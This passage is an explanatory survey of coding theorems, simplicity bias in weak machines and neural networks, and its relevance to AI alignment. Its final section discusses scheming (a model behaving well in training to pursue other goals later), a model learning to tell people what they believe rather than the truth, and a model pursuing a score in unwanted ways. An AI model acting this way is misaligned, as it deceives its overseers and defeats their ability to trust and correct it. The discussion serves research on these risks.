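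"Fast" here means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the string's length, n. If a fast algorithm outputs x with probability δ, the theorem should guarantee that x has a fast program of about log₂(1/δ) bits. Guaranteeing this is difficult because drawing strings from a distribution can be much easier than calculating their probabilities. Finding δ may require counting how many of exponentially many coin-toss sequences lead to x.

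Later researchers made progress by allowing the program to use randomness as well:

| Measure | What counts as a description of x | Upper bound for samplable distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Kᵗ | A program that outputs x within t steps | log₂(1/δ) + O(log n), under the 2009 assumption |
| rKt | A randomised program, charged for its length plus the logarithm of its running time | About 2 log₂(1/δ) + O(log n), proved |
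| pKᵗ | A program that can read a random string shared by sender and receiver | log₂(1/δ) + O(log n), proved |
| rKᵗ | A randomised program that outputs x within t steps with probability at least 2/3 | log₂(1/δ) + O(log n) for most samples, if one-way functions do not exist |

Lu, Oliveira and Marius Zimand proved the bounds for rKt and pKᵗ in 2022. With rKt, a string of probability 2^(−20) has a description of about 40 bits, twice the ideal length, plus the logarithmic term. Lu and Oliveira (2022) explain in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient method of finding the descriptions can do much better than this factor of two.

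The bound for pKᵗ has no such factor. It is also the closest proved counterpart to what the 2018 experiment tested for, because pKᵗ is essentially the negative logarithm of a string's probability when a universal machine runs random programs under a time limit. However, the description of x can change with the shared random string. Hirahara and colleagues call the measure somewhat artificial for data compression, where sender and receiver may have no random string in common.

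Their own theorem concerns rKᵗ, which requires one fixed program. They construct short descriptions for any distribution in which a fast algorithm can estimate each bit's probability from the bits before it. The method builds on arithmetic coding, which starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it at each bit in proportion to that bit's probability. A probable string ends with a wide interval, which takes few bits to specify. The encoder and decoder must use identical probabilities, but two runs of a randomised estimator can differ slightly. The construction therefore adds a small random shift to the estimates and rounds them, so that the two runs almost always produce the same values. Recording the shift adds only a few bits to the code.

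If one-way functions do not exist, this covers most samples from every samplable distribution. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on such functions. Hirahara and colleagues also proved that a conditional form of the theorem, in which the program receives a second string as a hint, holds on average exactly when one-way functions do not exist. If secure cryptography is possible, the conditional form is therefore false. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira write in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) that, as of October 2026, nobody had proved an optimal coding theorem for rKᵗ that covers all samplable distributions.

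None of these theorems validates the 2018 experiment. They concern general-purpose programs whose time limit grows with the length of the string, whereas the experiment stopped four-state machines after a fixed number of steps. They also don't cover descriptions within a weaker class. A string that transducers often produce must have a fairly short program on a general computer, but it need not have a short description as a transducer and an input.

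The error terms are also too large for strings of twelve bits. Goldberg and colleagues give a bound for the time-limited universal distribution in which the error grows with the length of the sampling program, and a program that enumerates and runs machines could easily take hundreds of bits. The O(log n) terms in the table include unknown factors. For n = 12, log₂ n is about 3.6, so a factor of ten would give an error of 36 bits, about the gap between the lowest and highest estimates in Zenil's test of instruction counts.

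## From weak machines to neural networks

A neural network computes a function from inputs to outputs, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine which function. One argument that networks favour simple functions starts from algorithmic probability:

1. A universal machine that runs random programs favours simple outputs.
2. A network of fixed size is not universal, because its memory and running time are limited.
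3. Machines weaker than universal ones also favour simple outputs.
4. A network with random weights therefore tends to compute a simple function.
5. Among the functions that fit the training data, training finds each one about as often as random weights would produce it.
6. Trained networks therefore tend to compute simple functions.

The 2018 experiments by Zenil and colleagues bear only on the claim about weaker machines. They involved no neural networks and no training.

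Even for that claim, work on neural networks mostly relies on *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018), which derived a limit on the probability of complex outputs. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) does cite Zenil's team for evidence about transducers. It describes their experiment as a comparison with random universal machines on random inputs, although the Turing machines in it were small and started on blank tapes. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, mostly cite Dingle and Chris Mingard rather than Zenil's team. For example, Joar Skalse's 2020 essay *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* presents research that Skalse did with Mingard, Valle Pérez and Louis.

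### A bound for simple maps

Take a map f from the 2ⁿ strings of n bits to some set of outputs, and let P(x) be the share of inputs that f sends to x. Anyone who has f and n can run f on every input and tabulate all the probabilities. A standard code then gives each output a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits. The codeword, plus a fixed routine that rebuilds the table, is a program for x. If K(x|f,n) is the length of the shortest program for x when f and n come free of charge, then

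P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n) + O(1)).

If f and n have short descriptions, getting them free saves little, so K(x|f,n) is close to K(x). Dingle and colleagues then replace the uncomputable K with an estimate from a compression algorithm, and let two constants absorb the errors:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b).

This last step is an assumption that needs testing. The constant a is roughly log₂(number of outputs) divided by the highest estimated complexity, and b is 0 by default.

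Unlike the coding theorem, this derivation does not require f to simulate anything. The decoder is an ordinary program outside the map, so the map itself can be as weak as a transducer. The bound has five conditions:

| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| The map has a much shorter description than a typical output | A complicated map can favour arbitrary patterns of its own |
| There are far more inputs than outputs | Otherwise the probabilities have little room to vary |
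| There are many outputs | Small systems have quirks that hide the trend |
| The map is nonlinear | A linear map cannot favour any output |
| Few outputs are pseudorandom | Compression would wrongly rate strings such as the digits of π as complex |

One of their maps broke the first condition. It multiplied a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s and wrote a 1 wherever the result was not negative. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1 percent of the outputs, but the frequent outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. Simplicity bias appeared when the team built matrices by repeatedly shifting a single simple row. A map can therefore be strongly biased without favouring simple outputs, and a map with no bias can also satisfy the bound.

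### Why some simple outputs are rare

The coding theorem also gives a lower bound on the probability of x, which relies on the machine being able to run the shortest program for x. A fixed map may be unable to run that program. If only one of the map's 2ⁿ inputs leads to x, then x has probability 2^(−n), however simple x is.

Dingle and colleagues showed in 2020 that such outputs must come from unusual inputs. One can specify an input p by giving its output x and its position in the list of inputs that lead to x. Therefore

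K(p|f,n) ≤ K(x|f,n) + log₂(number of inputs that lead to x) + O(1).

If x is both simple and rare, the right-hand side is small, so every input that leads to x is also simple, and few inputs are simple. Outputs whose probabilities are at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most 2^(−Δ+1), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10, that is about one in 500. A random input therefore usually produces an output whose probability is near the bound, even if most outputs have probabilities far below it.

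### Tests on a transducer and a perceptron

The 2020 paper tested these predictions on a random transducer with five states that wrote one bit for each bit it read. The team ran it on all 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) inputs of 30 bits. Complex outputs had low probabilities, as the bound predicts. Differences in string length could have produced the 2018 correlations, but not this result, because every output had 30 bits. The team measured complexity by compression, which avoids the disputed Turing machine counts.

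Some simple outputs were rare. Fifteen 0s followed by fifteen 1s is a simple string, but a machine with five states cannot count to fifteen, so it produces this string only if the input changes at the right point. Some of the random transducers showed no bias, although every biased one the team observed favoured simple outputs. The paper does not report how many of each kind there were. A transducer that copies its input is unbiased, because it produces every string equally often.

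The other test used a perceptron, the simplest neural network, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. It had seven binary inputs, and its seven weights and threshold took three bits each, so the team could try all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) settings. Each setting gives a function, which can be written as a string of 128 bits, each the output for one possible input. Again, complex functions had low probabilities.

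Here too, simplicity does not guarantee a high probability. "Exactly one of the first two inputs is 1" is a simple function, but no perceptron can compute it. The weighted sums for 01 and 10 add up to the same total as those for 00 and 11, so no threshold can separate the two pairs. The paper's own example describes one function as much rarer than another, but a perceptron can compute neither.

These tests differ in design from the 2018 experiment, in which Zenil's team varied the transducer along with its input. Dingle's team fixed one machine and varied only its input. Sampling the weights of a neural network is like Dingle's design, with the architecture as the fixed machine and the weights as its input. One could also treat the 2018 procedure of decoding and running transducers as a single fixed map, but no transducer can carry out that procedure. The 2018 counts therefore don't show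 that an individual weak machine is biased.

### Networks with random weights

In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) introduced the term "parameter-function map" for the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output, and could express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion random sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. All the frequent functions had low complexity. A curve with no adjustable parameters fitted the frequencies and implied that they span 39 orders of magnitude, although sampling could confirm only the top of that range.

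They also connected the bias to generalisation, meaning accuracy on examples outside the training set. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights label all m training examples correctly. If training chooses among such weights in proportion to their probability, then with confidence 1 − δ the expected error ε on new examples satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

For a network trained to sort 10,000 images of handwritten digits into two classes, this limited the error to at most 13.4 percent, and the actual error was 2.3 percent. The limit implies a P(U) of roughly 2^(−2,000), far larger than the 2^(−10,000) chance of guessing every label correctly by tossing coins. On a harder set of photographs, the limit was 48.5 percent, barely better than guessing, and the actual error was 32 percent.

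This work could not separate simplicity bias from other features of the networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the strength of the bias. They used ten-layer networks with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Increasing σ, the spread of the initial weights, from 1 to 8 makes such networks behave chaotically and weakens their preference for simple functions. The team trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. Networks with σ = 8 did much worse than those with σ = 1 on simple target functions, and both did poorly on very complex ones.

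The team estimated that even at σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Complex functions were still more likely overall, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If the probability of each function falls like 2^(−K), the two trends cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. The σ = 1 networks came close to this. If the probability falls only like 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 are together about a million times as likely as those of complexity 0.

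A simplicity bias can therefore be very large by ordinary standards yet too weak to help a network generalise. The 2018 paper can't show whether the bias in weak machines is strong enough, because rank correlations don't measure how steeply the probabilities fall as complexity increases.

Mingard and colleagues trained larger networks on 1,000 images of digits and 5,000 photographs, and the error again rose with σ. When they replaced up to half of the digit labels with random ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the strongly biased networks shrank.

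In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested untrained language models. They repeatedly initialised GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with random weights and had it generate a sequence of ten binary digits each time. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Sequences with short blocks were exponentially more common, and trained versions of GPT-2 had an even stronger bias towards them. However, this measure detects only repetition, so nine 0s followed by a 1 has the maximum complexity of 10.

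In *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose weights take only two values. They trained 200 networks of each of five sizes on images of digits, cut the weight tables into 4 × 4 blocks and added up complexity estimates from the Coding Theorem Method. These totals tracked the training error more closely than entropy did. But they describe the weights rather than the function the network computes, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. The experiment also depends on the Coding Theorem Method, which Vitányi disputes.

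### A theorem about small weights

A different route to simplicity goes through the size of the weights. Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped transformers, which apply the same block of computation repeatedly and gain a memory cell at each step. Their weights must be multiples of a fixed number δ, up to a maximum size. Among all such networks that compute a function f, the smallest possible weight norm satisfies

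min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The left side is at least the number of non-zero weights.

The proof first shows that a network with few non-zero weights has a short description, because locating each of m such weights takes about log₂ m bits. It then shows the converse by storing a program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights, where each non-zero weight again carries about log₂ K(f) bits, and letting the rest of the network run the program. The weight counts from the formula and this construction converge slowly as programs get longer. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights, but the construction uses more than 370,000.

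The theorem requires a universal network, one that can run any program, so it does not support the claim about weak machines. It also concerns only the best possible network, not the one that training finds. Musat's partial results on random weights are negative. In very wide looped networks with independently drawn weights, either small norms almost never occur or almost no network ever produces output.

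### Objections to the argument

Some initialisations, such as σ = 8, weaken the bias but do not remove it. Mingard and colleagues call these networks artificial. In networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and pass on positive ones unchanged, σ made almost no difference.

A more serious objection is that training doesn't sample weights at random. Gradient descent starts from one set of weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the functions learned by two training methods closely matched the predictions of random sampling, with some scatter. They could not test the plain version of gradient descent, which failed to fit the data. Mingard's team found a similar match for the complexity of the learned functions, but again mainly on functions with seven inputs. They expect that much of the recent progress in large language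 models comes from biases of the training process itself.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that training reliably finds simple solutions. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, they designed a training objective that rewards short descriptions and hand-built a transformer that scored well on it and generalised well. Standard training from random weights failed to find any such solution.

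The choice of reference machine matters for functions as it does for short strings, though the usual reply is that several measures of simplicity agree in practice. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlated with the size of its smallest logical formula and with how often its output changes when an input bit flips. These measures can still conflict. For example, a function that reports whether the number of 1s is odd has a very short program, but its output changes with every flip, so it is as complex as possible by the bit-flip measure. The experiments support a bias toward functions that are simple for neural networks. That kind of simplicity overlaps with low Kolmogorov complexity but is not identical to it.

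### Uses in AI alignment

Alignment researchers use the argument to predict how a model will behave in situations its training did not cover. If many functions fit the training data, the model will probably have learned one of the simpler ones. This is reassuring only if the intended behaviour is simpler than the alternatives. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu worry that a model trained to answer questions truthfully might instead learn to say what a human would believe, which could be the simpler rule. Mingard's experiments give this concern some support. The strongly biased networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, one that fit all the training data but gave wrong answers elsewhere.

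The argument also comes up in debates about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. One argument for expecting scheming is that far more goals would lead a model to scheme than to behave well for its own sake. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalise, since most functions that fit the training data fail on new data. The experiments on random weights support their objection to counting all functions equally. But the experiments do not rule out scheming, because one can repeat the argument with each possibility weighted by its simplicity.

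Joe Carlsmith examines that version in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Almost any long-term goal can give a model a reason to perform well in training, so a schemer's goal could be simpler than the one its developers intended. Carlsmith expects the advantage to be small, because a capable model already has the relevant concepts and needs few extra bits to specify one. But if probability fell like 2^(−K), a goal only 20 bits simpler than another would be about a million times as likely. No experiment comes close to that precision. The bound allows functions of equal complexity to differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has measured the complexity of a goal inside a network.

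The experiments measure the complexity of functions, which reveals little about the goals behind them. "Win at chess" is a simple goal, but the function that picks a winning move in every position is hard to describe without a long search. A schemer and an honest model that give the same answers throughout training compute the same function on those inputs, so a simplicity bias can favour one over the other only because of how they behave on other inputs. A simple goal may still be unsafe. "Maximise the score" is shorter than a full account of what people want, and a model could pursue it in ways they would never accept.
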